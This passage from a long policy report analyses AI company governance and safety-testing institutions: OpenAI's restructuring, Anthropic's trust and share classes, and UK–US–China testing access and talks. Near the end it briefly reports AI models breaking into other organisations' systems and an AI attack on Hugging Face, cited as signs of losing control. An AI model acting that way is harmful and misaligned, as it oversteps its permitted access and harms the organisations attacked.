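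The campaign group Not For Private Gain had asked the attorneys general to block OpenAI's original restructuring plan. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counted 20 concessions and judged the result a substantial improvement, though "still inherently contrary" to the charitable mission. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

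Weissman's description leaves out November 2023, when the nonprofit tried to control the company and failed. His worry about the present board is still reasonable, because nearly all the people who supervised the company for the nonprofit in October 2025 also directed the company, so they were checking their own decisions. The condition on separate directors helps only a little. According to WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*, the minimum is two, and two people cannot outvote the rest.

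The more valuable change is probably the committee's power over a single release. The committee can object by holding back one model for a month, without risking the whole company, whereas a board that can only dismiss the chief executive has to start a crisis to object to anything. OpenAI slowed a model in August 2026 but has not said whether the committee was involved.

Enforcement now rests with two elected officials. They have lawyers, a right to advance notice, and can go to court, which is far more than members of the public have. But they also have many other duties, and their successors may care less about AI.

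### Musk's lawsuit

Donors can also sometimes sue over a charity's mission. Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, sued in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew the case in June and brought a new one in federal court in August. He argued that Altman and Brockman had persuaded him to support a nonprofit and then used it for private gain. OpenAI replied that Musk had once wanted a for-profit company under his own control and was now trying to slow a competitor.

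In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to halt OpenAI's restructuring while Elon Musk's lawsuit went on, but offered an early trial. She thought it debatable whether Musk's emails and other messages amounted to an enforceable contract or trust. In May 2026, a jury rejected Musk's $150 billion suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

Musk's defeat is weak evidence on whether OpenAI drifted. A donor has to show that the gift came with terms a court can enforce and that the claim was filed in time, and can lose on either point even if the mission has changed. Few donors could pay for two years of litigation, and Musk, who could, also owned a rival company. The attorneys general, who did not have to prove what Musk had been promised, got much more from OpenAI than he did.

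The suit was still useful to outsiders, since Sutskever's account of the merger talks comes from his testimony in it. Future donors to an AI charity could write the purpose into the gift, say what should happen if the charity abandons that purpose, and name someone who can enforce the terms.

### How Anthropic's trust works

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation that added a special class of shares, called Class T, owned by the Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that these shares pay no dividends and carry no vote on ordinary business, but they let the trustees elect and remove some of the company's directors. The number of those directors was to grow over time and as Anthropic raised more money.

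The trust now elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, although one of those four seats requires extra approval, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The trust has places for five trustees, who serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. The sitting trustees fill vacancies by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. Trustees own no shares in Anthropic, as the company stressed when Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, joined them (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI's foundation, by contrast, gets richer as OpenAI does.

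The trustees' power is indirect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic's filing rules out any role for the trust in daily management or strategy. The trustees must get advance notice of certain steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. If they disapprove, they can talk to their directors or replace them.

A right to elect a majority also gives less control while a seat is empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) works out who sat on the board in early October 2026. The trust's directors were Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and an investor, Yasmin Razavi, held the other three seats. Jay Kreps had resigned in May and the trust had not replaced him, which left three directors on each side, with the chief executive entitled to break a tie. Narasimhan had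 joined only in April, so the trust had filled all four of its seats for only a few weeks.

The trust therefore had little chance to stop the most important change so far, Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its general promise to pause. The trust gained the right to a fourth seat that same month. Under Anthropic's policy, the board approves such changes after consulting the trust, and the trustees may have agreed with this one. The trust has never publicly removed a director or overruled the company's management.

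Another doubt is whether the trustees know enough about AI safety. Besides Bernanke, they are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity, Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher and one of the first trustees, left in 2024 for the US AI Safety Institute. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Such a body may be able to judge whether managers are honest, but it is less suited to judging whether a test result justifies a delay. For that, the trustees would need expert advice from somebody other than the managers whose plans are in question.

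### Who can overrule the trust?

When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it also announced a "failsafe" that would let a supermajority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise over time. Anthropic reasoned that the design was an experiment and might need repair. It did not publish the size of the majority, so outsiders could not tell whether the trust was a real constraint or whether two or three big investors could override it.

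Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, complained that the rules were still secret a few days before the listing documents came out. The charter then in force did not contain the failsafe. As loops noted, turning the trust's share into an ordinary one required the trust's own consent, so any way around the trustees had to be in the trust agreement. Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026) reports that Anthropic filed the trust and founder agreements as exhibits on 26 October. A listing exposes a company to impatient investors, but this one also forced Anthropic to release documents that people had requested for three years without success.

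The listing also gave special voting rights to the founders and to other employees. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. If no majority of the founders agrees, the share's votes follow those of the public shareholders. The share lapses once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Employees other than the founders get Class E shares, which carry votes only on a few protected matters.

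Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, outside investors cannot dismantle it alone, which addresses the main fear about the 2023 failsafe. But in a conflict the trust would probably be opposing the founders, so the employees would decide. At OpenAI in 2023, more than nine in ten employees sided with the chief executive. Anthropic has given its employees a similar kind of power through a formal vote.

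Anthropic's employees may be different. Many joined because of the mission, and they would vote on a written proposal rather than sign a letter over a frantic weekend. But they also own a lot of Anthropic stock, and anyone who leaves for a rival loses their Class E shares, so the employees most likely to quit in protest would lose their vote by leaving.

| Situation | Who would probably prevail |
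|---|---|
| Public investors want faster releases and the founders do not | The founders |
| The trust's directors want to replace the chief executive | The trust, if it has filled all four seats and the founders and employees do not overrule it |
| The founders and employees want to weaken the trust | The founders and employees, on Mowshowitz's reading |
| Most of the founders have left | The trust, facing a board with staggered three-year terms |

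The last row matters because a company eventually loses its founders and their good intentions. Once the Class F share is gone, the board will split into three groups of similar size, with only one up for election each year, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. That would slow down a hostile investor, but also anyone trying to correct a board that had gone wrong.

KSL also reports that Anthropic uses an exemption for companies with a controlling shareholder to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors. The same committee gets notice of new trustees. The existing trustees still choose them, but Amodei, one of the people the trustees exist to check, learns of the choice beforehand.

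Delaware requires only a statement to shareholders every two years, but Anthropic plans to publish its *Public Benefit Report* (2026) every year, with closing comments from the trust. One of the company's five measures of success is that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved", which gives readers a definite standard for judging later editions. Because the company assesses itself, the trust's comments will be useful mainly where they disagree with the company's assessment.

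### What Danish foundations can teach

Foundations control several of Denmark's largest companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. The founder gives shares to a foundation and cannot take them back. The foundation's charter sets its purpose, its board elects the company's directors, and a public authority supervises the foundation. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 28% of Novo Nordisk's capital but 77% of the votes.

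*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and Kuhn, 2018) compared Danish companies owned by foundations with companies with other kinds of owner. The foundations kept their shares for longer, and their companies changed managers less often, borrowed less and were more likely to survive. Supporters of foundation ownership often quote a 40-year survival rate of about 60%, against 10% for other companies.

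The gap is hard to interpret because founders choose which companies to give away. Suppose that of 100 new companies, 25 are alive after 20 years and 10 after 40. If founders only hand over companies that have already lasted 20 years, 40% of foundation-owned companies (10 of 25) will last 40 years, compared with 10% of all companies, even if foundation ownership has no effect on survival. Researchers can compare companies of similar age and size, but they cannot assign owners at random.

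Hansmann and Thomsen compared more than 100 foundation-owned Danish companies with one another. They measured how much distance each foundation kept from the company's managers, for instance by having fewer people on both boards. Companies whose foundations kept more distance earned better returns. This too is a correlation, and a foundation may get more involved because its company is badly run. Still, the result favours separate boards, which OpenAI mostly lacks.

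The Danish companies seem to do about as well as others, even though many economists would expect a company to be badly run if nobody at the top gets rich from its profits. But their survival and returns don't show whether they also keep to a public mission. A brewery can last a century by pleasing its customers, without ever having to hold back its best product for fear of a disaster while a rival sells a similar one.

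Danish foundations do use their power. In October 2025, Novo Nordisk's chairman and six other directors announced that they would leave after disagreeing with the Novo Nordisk Foundation about how fast to change the business, which was losing ground to a competitor. The foundation's chairman took over as chairman of the company's board. The foundation won easily, partly because its demands gave investors and staff no reason to go elsewhere.

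### When everybody else can leave

OpenAI's old board and the Novo Nordisk Foundation had similar rights on paper. To see why one could use them and the other could not, suppose a board thinks that replacing the chief executive would improve the company's effect on safety by g. If so many employees and partners leave that the company collapses, and a less careful rival hires them, safety gets worse by l. With a probability q of collapse, the board should act only if

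(1 − q)·g > q·l

If g = 2 and l = 3, the board should act when q is below 40%. At 90%, the expected result is 0.2 − 2.7 = −2.5, so a board that cares only about safety should back down, even if it has the legal right to act. The managers know this. A chief executive whose staff would also leave can therefore in effect veto the board's decision, even though no charter grants that power.

A smaller intervention can be easier to use. If delaying one release gains only 0.5, and there is a 5% risk of a collapse that loses 3, the expected gain is 0.475 and the expected loss is 0.15. This is a good argument for letting overseers see test results, hire their own experts, hold back a release and, as a last resort, dismiss somebody. OpenAI's arrangement is now better than Anthropic's in this respect, because OpenAI's committee can stop a product directly, while Anthropic's trust has to work through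 directors.

Investors' power depends on whether the company still needs them. Anthropic gave its largest partners Class N shares, which carry no votes on general matters. Zinner reports that Amazon owned 14.6% of the company after the listing and Google 13.4%. But these companies also sell Anthropic its computing power and finance part of it, and their contracts give them rights beyond those attached to their shares. Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes instead of rent for chips. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic is in breach. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets.

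Pausing a release could make Anthropic miss a revenue target. The trustees would then have to weigh a safety benefit they cannot measure precisely against a known sum of money. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors ask whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Zinner cautions that there is no evidence that a supplier has used its rights to pressure Anthropic, and suppliers with billions in its shares would be unlikely to want to ruin it.

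The listing has made Anthropic less dependent on them for now. Google and AMD, a chip maker, had promised Anthropic $12.5 billion on certain conditions. They have now spent that money on shares, so Anthropic no longer has to meet those conditions to receive it. The company expects to keep about $117 billion from the share sales. It owes about $70.7 billion under its contracts in the 12 months from the end of September 2026, so the proceeds would cover roughly 20 months of payments at that rate. But its longer-term commitments come to about $900 billion, which it can pay only by selling a great deal of AI or raising more money. The trust's best chance to insist on a long pause may therefore come in the next year or two, while Anthropic can still afford one.

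## How does drift affect the trust of outsiders, allies and rival states?

Most people who rely on a safety institute or a company's safety team cannot sue it, fund it or choose its directors, so they can only decide how much to believe its claims. This is true of independent researchers, allied governments and rival states, but each group needs to believe different claims.

| Kind of trust | What an outsider has to believe | What can undermine it |
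|---|---|---|
| **Competence** | The staff would find a serious fault if there were one | Specialists leave, tests go out of date or developers withhold models |
| **Independence** | The staff would report the fault even if a minister, an owner or a developer wanted to hide it | The head depends on a patron, or bad results stop appearing |
| **Intentions** | The staff will use what they learn to make AI safer | The body also has to help one company or country win |

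Each kind affects p, which in the 2019 inequality is the probability that a rival is being careful. Suppose a developer puts p at 50%. A tester reports serious faults at 80% of careless developers and mistakenly reports them at 10% of careful ones. If the rival passes, p rises to 0.45 ÷ 0.55, or 82%. Under the first set of payoffs in that example, being careful is the better choice once p exceeds two thirds, so the developer will now be careful too.

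But suppose the tester hides half of its bad results and announces a pass instead. Its staff are as skilled as before, but a pass now raises p only to 0.475 ÷ 0.775, or 61%, and the developer cuts corners. A tester that had become less competent and missed half of what it used to find would produce the same figure. Doubts about the tester's intentions can do even more damage, because a rival that expects the tester to give its secrets to a competitor or an army will refuse the test, and p stays at 50%.

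### Critics of the institutes and the companies

When the UK institute changed its name in February 2025, Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the research group AI Now, took its partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI for defence. Khlaaf argued that military use could itself endanger national security, because frontier models have cyber weaknesses and attackers may be able to extract sensitive data from them. Khlaaf welcomed the chance that the institute would study these risks, but warned against "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" that clears a system before it is ready, and called for evaluations insulated from industry partnerships.

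This worry is mainly about independence. A tester that works with the defence ministry and needs models from the companies has two partners who would like a system to pass. The institute's later reports on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models suggest that it has not been lenient with frontier models in general. But Khlaaf was writing about military systems, and any tests of those are probably secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the warning came true.

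The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted, much as Peter Kyle did, that its focus had been on security "from the start". But Fortune (2025) pointed out that the institute had once invited applications for grants to study societal questions. Researchers who remembered the invitation had a small reason to doubt the institute's next statement about itself.

In the US, the doubts about independence are more serious. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, cites two former officials who said that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had also stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. NIST does list an assessment of a Chinese model, published that month, so publication may not have stopped completely. If the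 missing reports were mostly on American models, the halt made the existing imbalance worse.

Critics quoted in the story fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan" experts who would serve the public. Nobody has shown that the White House changed a finding. But outsiders cannot rule it out when they see no findings, and that damages trust even if the staff are doing honest work.

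Outsiders cannot see into the centre, and the American administration has also kept secret the framework for giving the government early access to models. The framework resulted from the June 2026 order on testing. According to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, members of Congress and many organisations have demanded its release, and some have sued for it.

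Trust in the companies' own safety work is also weak, even among people who do it. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that "neither company is acting with responsibility". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied that he believed the company was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports both statements. For an outsider deciding whether to rely on Anthropic's assurances, the lack of a plan is about as troubling as Coxon's criticism.

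These two people don't speak for most of the staff. Public polls are a poor substitute because they mostly measure fear of the technology. For example, the America First Policy Institute's *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support* cites a poll in which 83% of respondents worried that foreign adversaries, terrorists or criminals could exploit advanced AI. The institute is close to the administration. A person can also share that worry without having an opinion of CAISI or OpenAI's safety staff.

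### What a focus on security can buy

The same poll is better evidence for the main argument for a security mandate, because it found wide support for more government action to secure the most advanced AI. The argument is that politicians who disagree about bias or misinformation can often agree about the threat of terrorism, so an institute that tests AI for weapons and cyberattack risks may be more likely to survive a change of government. The House committee's unanimous vote for the American centre in June 2026 fits this view.

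A security role can also make the testers more competent. Anyone can check whether a model answers a question about a dangerous virus, but judging whether the answer would have solved a problem that delayed a past weapons programme takes secret knowledge of such programmes. Staff with security clearance can get that knowledge from the intelligence agencies, which are more likely to share it with a body they regard as one of their own.

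The British institute kept the developers' confidence after it changed its name. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) calls the institute "so trusted" that it was the only body outside the US to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models that year. In May, *‘Dangerous’ Mythos Is Showcasing London’s AI Skills* (Olson, 2026) argued that Britain was better placed than the US to oversee AI. Anthropic had good reason to want skilled testers for a model that could find weaknesses in critical software. Its choice is therefore strong evidence that it trusted the institute's competence, but weaker evidence that it trusted the institute's independence, which a developer may not want.

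A security mandate has not reliably brought more funding. Some people told the Associated Press that closer ties with the White House could bring the American centre more prominence and perhaps more funding. Its budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, although its mandate is much more closely tied to national security. OpenAI has asked policymakers to increase the centre's funding. That request is welcome, but a company might also prefer to be tested by a body that rarely publishes.

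Security clearance lets an institute's staff learn more but limits what they can tell outsiders, so it can raise competence while making independence harder to check. Britain has dealt with a similar problem in overseeing its spy agencies. Its Intelligence and Security Committee, made up of parliamentarians, reads secret material about the agencies and publishes what it safely can. A small panel with the same kind of clearance could read an institute's classified tests and tell the public whether ministers or companies had interfered with them.

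### How Britain lost access to American models

The US and UK institutes began as close partners. In April 2024, the two governments agreed that their institutes would build a common approach to testing and run at least one joint exercise on a publicly available model, as the IET's *US and UK sign landmark agreement to improve safety of AI* reported.

By mid-2026, Washington had taken over much of the decision about which foreigners could use American models. When the export-control directive of June 2026 cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Keir Starmer, then still prime minister, asked for an exemption. A source told *The Telegraph* there was "zero chance" of one, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. Officials had apparently not meant to single out Britain or Europe. In July, after the government had lifted the directive, *The White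 House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for the lists of partners that could use their most capable cyber models. The White House called the arrangement voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

On 1 September, Anthropic bypassed the British institute for the first time, releasing Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to the institute. Anthropic said the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the US government to expand access to other countries. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers. But the British institute did test OpenAI's Astra model, which was released the same week.

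On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Two days later, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

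In *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, Stan (2026) quotes a senior American official, who said the US wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners, "because they're American companies", and had followed this policy with every new frontier model. Either American testers finished with Astra before British testers got it, or the policy was newer than the official suggested.

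Britain's public response was mild. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, the Cabinet Office said that the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with companies including Anthropic. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it had not had access to the model. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied Washington behind the scenes. On 11 October, *The Telegraph* reported that the White House had reversed its decision, allowing the institute to resume testing unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*).

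The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, interpreted the reversal as a sign that the Trump administration was softening its attitude to international work on AI safety. Two days before the *Telegraph* report, Trump's AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Britain does not seem to have secured the reversal by staying quiet about regulation. Narayan argued in a speech on 12 October that the companies could not be left to regulate themselves.

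Accounts of the episode usually say it lasted 17 days, the time between the Politico and *Telegraph* reports. But for Mythos 5.1, 40 days passed between its release and the news of the reversal. Both Butcher and Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) describe Anthropic's decision on that model as a response to the White House request. But Anthropic made that decision three weeks before anyone reported the request. Either the White House had asked earlier, or Anthropic acted on its own reading of what the government wanted.

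A short delay can matter a lot to a body that tests models before release. Suppose American agencies take the full 30 days that the June order allows them, and the British testers need two weeks. The developer can release its model after 30 days if both test at the same time, but it has to wait 44 days if the British can start only after the Americans finish. In a close race, the extra two weeks give the developer a reason to skip the British test.

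### Was drift to blame?

The White House did not accuse the British institute of poor work, so the episode is little evidence about trust in its competence. Kommersant also mentions Trump's reported view that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models. That view is closer to distrust of the institute's intentions, though "globalist" is an odd description of an institute that answers to a single national government.

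Britain's confidence in American intentions suffered more. The institute still has staff whom developers respect, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that it can no longer take its privileged access for granted. Officials in other countries may draw the same conclusion. If the US can interrupt access for one of its closest allies, an institute in Kenya or Singapore has little reason to rely on American goodwill.

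The British institute's own drift cannot explain the interruption. By September 2026, "security" had been in its name for a year and a half, and it had close links with the intelligence agencies. The new name did not protect the institute's standing in Washington, though ministers may have hoped it would.

The American centre's drift may have contributed, because its founders had told it to work with allied institutes and its present mandate does not include this. An official at the centre who objected to the request could not have cited the current mandate in support. But the request came from a different office, and the centre could not have overruled the White House even under its old mandate. The request also came at a time of wider friction. In April, The National (2026) reported that Trump seemed to have frozen talks on a technology deal with Britain, partly over a British tax on digital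 services and British rules on food imports, neither of which concerns AI testing.

### A tester that has to watch its adversaries

The case for blaming drift looks stronger with China. NIST tells the American centre to assess "adversary" systems as well as American ones. Suppose a Chinese developer wanted to prove that its next model was safe, and offered it to the centre before release. The staff could look for faults, but the developer could not stop them from also telling the rest of the government how close China had come to the American frontier, or from giving the intelligence agencies, with which the centre has to coordinate, a list of weaknesses to exploit.

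Reassuring China would be no easier, because if the centre declared an American model safe, officials in Beijing would remember that it also has to promote American AI. A report that an American model was dangerous would be much more convincing, because the US would have nothing to gain from inventing it. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, makes a similar point in a passage quoted by the Center for American Progress. She thinks a good way to influence China is "to honestly show what we're observing", and calls OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face the most visceral evidence so far of what losing control of AI could look like. The think tank suggested that American officials open talks with a technical briefing on that attack and let the Chinese side ask questions.

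If this reasoning is right, relations with China should have worsened after June 2025, when the Commerce Department gave the centre its new mandate. The period before any institute had drifted is a useful baseline for checking this.

### China's place outside the system

China sent its vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, to Bletchley in November 2023, where he argued that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI. China signed the declaration, but it was not in the smaller group of governments and companies that agreed on the second day to work together on testing models before release. It was also not among the founders of the Network a year later.

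Chinese institutions then formed their own body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025, at the time of the Paris summit. It links universities, laboratories and state research institutes, and is meant to represent China in discussions with foreign safety institutes. It has no single testing staff comparable to Britain's. Because its name pairs safety with development, American officials have as much reason to ask about its other aims as Chinese officials have to ask about CAISI's.

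In July 2025, the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. China has since launched it, and Xi Jinping said at the opening that people should "ensure that AI is always under human control". The Center for American Progress describes the organisation as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American scheme to join allied countries in an AI supply chain. But Li made his proposal months before the US announced Pax Silica, so China must have had other motives at first. China had been a guest at the Bletchley summit, and may understandably have wanted a forum of its own.

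The association is older than the American centre's new mandate, so it cannot be a reaction to that mandate. Li's proposal came about seven weeks after the mandate and days after the White House published its AI Action Plan. But China had been asking for a larger say in the rules for AI since before Bletchley, so the timing alone does not show that the mandate led to the proposal.

### How China has responded

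Chinese researchers do not seem to regard AI safety as an American invention. A column in Jewish World Review cites the research group Concordia AI, which found that the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. The columnist thinks the difficulty is persuading officials that safety is not "another name for holding China back".

Some Chinese experts also accept that their country's models have weaknesses. A Chinese technical committee has published a realistic assessment of them, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (2026). The article also cites an evaluation that found the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 less reliable than American models at refusing requests for help with biological weapons. Experts in the two countries may disagree less about these weaknesses than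 about what the other side wants to do with that information.

The most detailed Chinese response to American policy appeared around the start of September 2026, in a post by the state broadcaster CCTV. Many observers took it as a statement of China's conditions for talks. The post set out two principles:

- The two sides should distinguish "a genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition".
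- The US should prove that any rules bind its own companies too. It should first investigate firms such as Anthropic, publish how they identify dangerous models, and let third parties audit them.

In the passages that the Center for American Progress translates, the post attacks the intentions behind the rules and the independence of those who would enforce them, but does not dispute any American test result. The first principle is particularly awkward for the American centre, whose mandate lists both biological weapons and the adoption of foreign AI systems, so a Chinese reader of one of its reports has to guess which purpose the report serves.

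The think tank argues that the US has largely met the second principle. State attorneys general have opened investigations into OpenAI, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. The think tank's assessment is too generous, because the audits are more than a year away and the federal testing framework is still secret. The framework reportedly exempts Chinese open-weight models, so it restricts American developers more than Chinese ones. That might reassure Beijing, but China cannot confirm it without access to the framework.

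### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments held no further direct talks on AI safety until 2026, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

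| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| **May** | Trump and Xi meet in Beijing and agree to set up a dialogue on AI between the two governments |
| **September** | Officials hold the first session during trade talks in the US |
| **Late September** | Trump and Xi, meeting at the White House, agree on a system for alerting each other to AI incidents |
| **November** | The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, says that the two sides expect to exchange ways of testing models before release |

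American groups that disagree on much else welcomed the U.S.-China AI safety talks. Rocco, in *Americans for Responsible Innovation Welcomes U.S.-China AI Safety Talks*, called the planned talks a significant step, and the America First Policy Institute praised Trump for bringing China to the table. CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) reported that Bessent called the September session "very successful".

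The two governments have promised each other fairly little. Bessent set out the plans in a speech on 10 November, described in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Trump had said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the dialogue contains no commitment to slow development. Two months earlier Bessent had ruled out a pause "because the Chinese won't pause", which is how a player in the race model would reason if it set p close to zero.

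So the simple prediction was wrong. The long break in talks began while the US institute still had its founding mandate, and talks resumed about a year after it received a new mandate to watch adversaries. In *How the US and China Can Step Back*, MacCarthy hoped that both sides would choose "safety and cooperation, not security and confrontation", but they have held talks while still pursuing security and confrontation. The most likely reason talks resumed is that AI became more frightening. Mythos appeared in April, and in July both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems.

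Who attended the talks is a better guide to the damage drift has done. Bessent, who took part, runs the Treasury. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) cites China's commerce ministry as saying the session was part of the two countries' trade consultations. The governments did not hold the talks through their safety institutes. This arrangement gives the talks powerful sponsors, but it also puts AI safety on the same agenda as tariffs. Either side could then offer a little more caution in return for cheaper exports or better chips. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, warns against this kind of bargaining because making AI safe takes sustained effort, and a government that does it as a grudging concession will do it badly.

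Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks trust between the two countries is "both unrealistic and unnecessary". He proposes that each work on safety for its own reasons while sharing warnings and methods with the other. A Chinese official's assurance that China takes a danger "very seriously" is worth little by itself. But a few hours of technical questions usually show whether the other side has thought hard about the danger and built anything to deal with it. In effect, Sheehan wants each side to judge the other's competence rather than its intentions.

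This is a sensible place to start, and an alert channel needs even less trust, because a government that receives a warning about a rogue AI agent can look for the agent on its own networks and will soon ignore a sender that raises false alarms. But an agreement to slow down requires more than competence, since a government can fully understand a danger and still carry on if it expects its rival to do the same. Sheehan concedes that his approach may not be enough.

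If the two sides exchange testing methods, as Bessent expects, they will need people who test models, and the American centre is an obvious candidate to supply them. Its mandate would then matter more than it has so far, because its staff would have to discuss tests with Chinese experts while working for a body that studies how to find weaknesses in Chinese systems. The Chinese experts would probably have conflicting duties of their own.

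### Distrust that drift did not cause

Several disputes would have kept the US and China suspicious of each other even if every institute had kept its founding mandate.

| Source of distrust | When it began | Would it exist without drift? |
|---|---|---|
| Military rivalry | Decades before the institutes | Yes |
| US controls on the export of advanced chips | October 2022 | Yes |
| China's absence from the testing agreement and the Network | 2023–24 | Yes, since it dates from their founding |
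| American accusations that Chinese firms copy models | 2025 | Mostly, though the US centre has since begun work on the problem |
| The US centre's tasks on adversaries and dominance | June 2025 | No |
| The US centre's silence about its results | Summer 2026 | Probably not |

The export controls are older than any of the safety institutes, and Chinese officials see them as an attempt to hold their country back. No change to the American centre's mandate would remove that grievance. The centre had no testing agreement with a Chinese developer under its old name either, so its new mandate did not end a working relationship.

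Drift has probably done harm by making distrust harder to repair. Two governments that suspect each other's motives can still use a technical body that both trust. The American centre was never very likely to become such a body, and is now even less likely to.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the British institute could act as an "honest broker", since it is not a product of either AI superpower. Its evaluation software, Inspect, is free for anyone to use, and several other institutes already use it, including in the US. It has also published findings against named American models, so a Chinese official has more reason to believe a British report on GPT-6 Astra than an American one. But it works with the British intelligence agencies and tested Kimi K3 together with the Americans. Since September 2026, Beijing has also known that the White House can interrupt the institute's access,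 so the institute will find it hard to convince Beijing that it is an honest broker.

### Rivals who measured each other's bombs

Some rivals have cooperated on safety without a neutral body. Castro (2025), in *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, cites Cold War collaboration between American and Soviet laboratories on reactor safety and the security of nuclear material. The work on nuclear material is a weaker precedent than it sounds, because the main laboratory programme began in 1994, when the Soviet Union no longer existed and Russia badly needed money, whereas the US and China are still in the middle of their race.

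A closer precedent is the 1988 exchange in which Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear test in Nevada and American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan. The visits were a response to a dispute over a 1974 treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. The two countries disagreed about how to measure an explosion, and the US suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. Both groups of scientists worked for weapons programmes, and nobody considered them neutral. The treaty came into force in 1990, with new rules for verification.

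The scientists could cooperate because the question was narrow and each side brought its own instruments, so neither had to trust the other's intentions. This suggests that a body with an openly national mandate can still take part in joint testing, as long as the other side can repeat the measurement.

The US and China could try something similar with open-weight models. Both would download the same Chinese model, agree on the tasks and the number of attempts, run the tests separately and compare the results. If the figures matched, each side would have good evidence of the other's competence. They would have to choose the tests carefully, because a method for detecting a dangerous ability can also help someone build that ability. Sheehan suggests sharing techniques that add far more to safety than to capability, such as one that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable.

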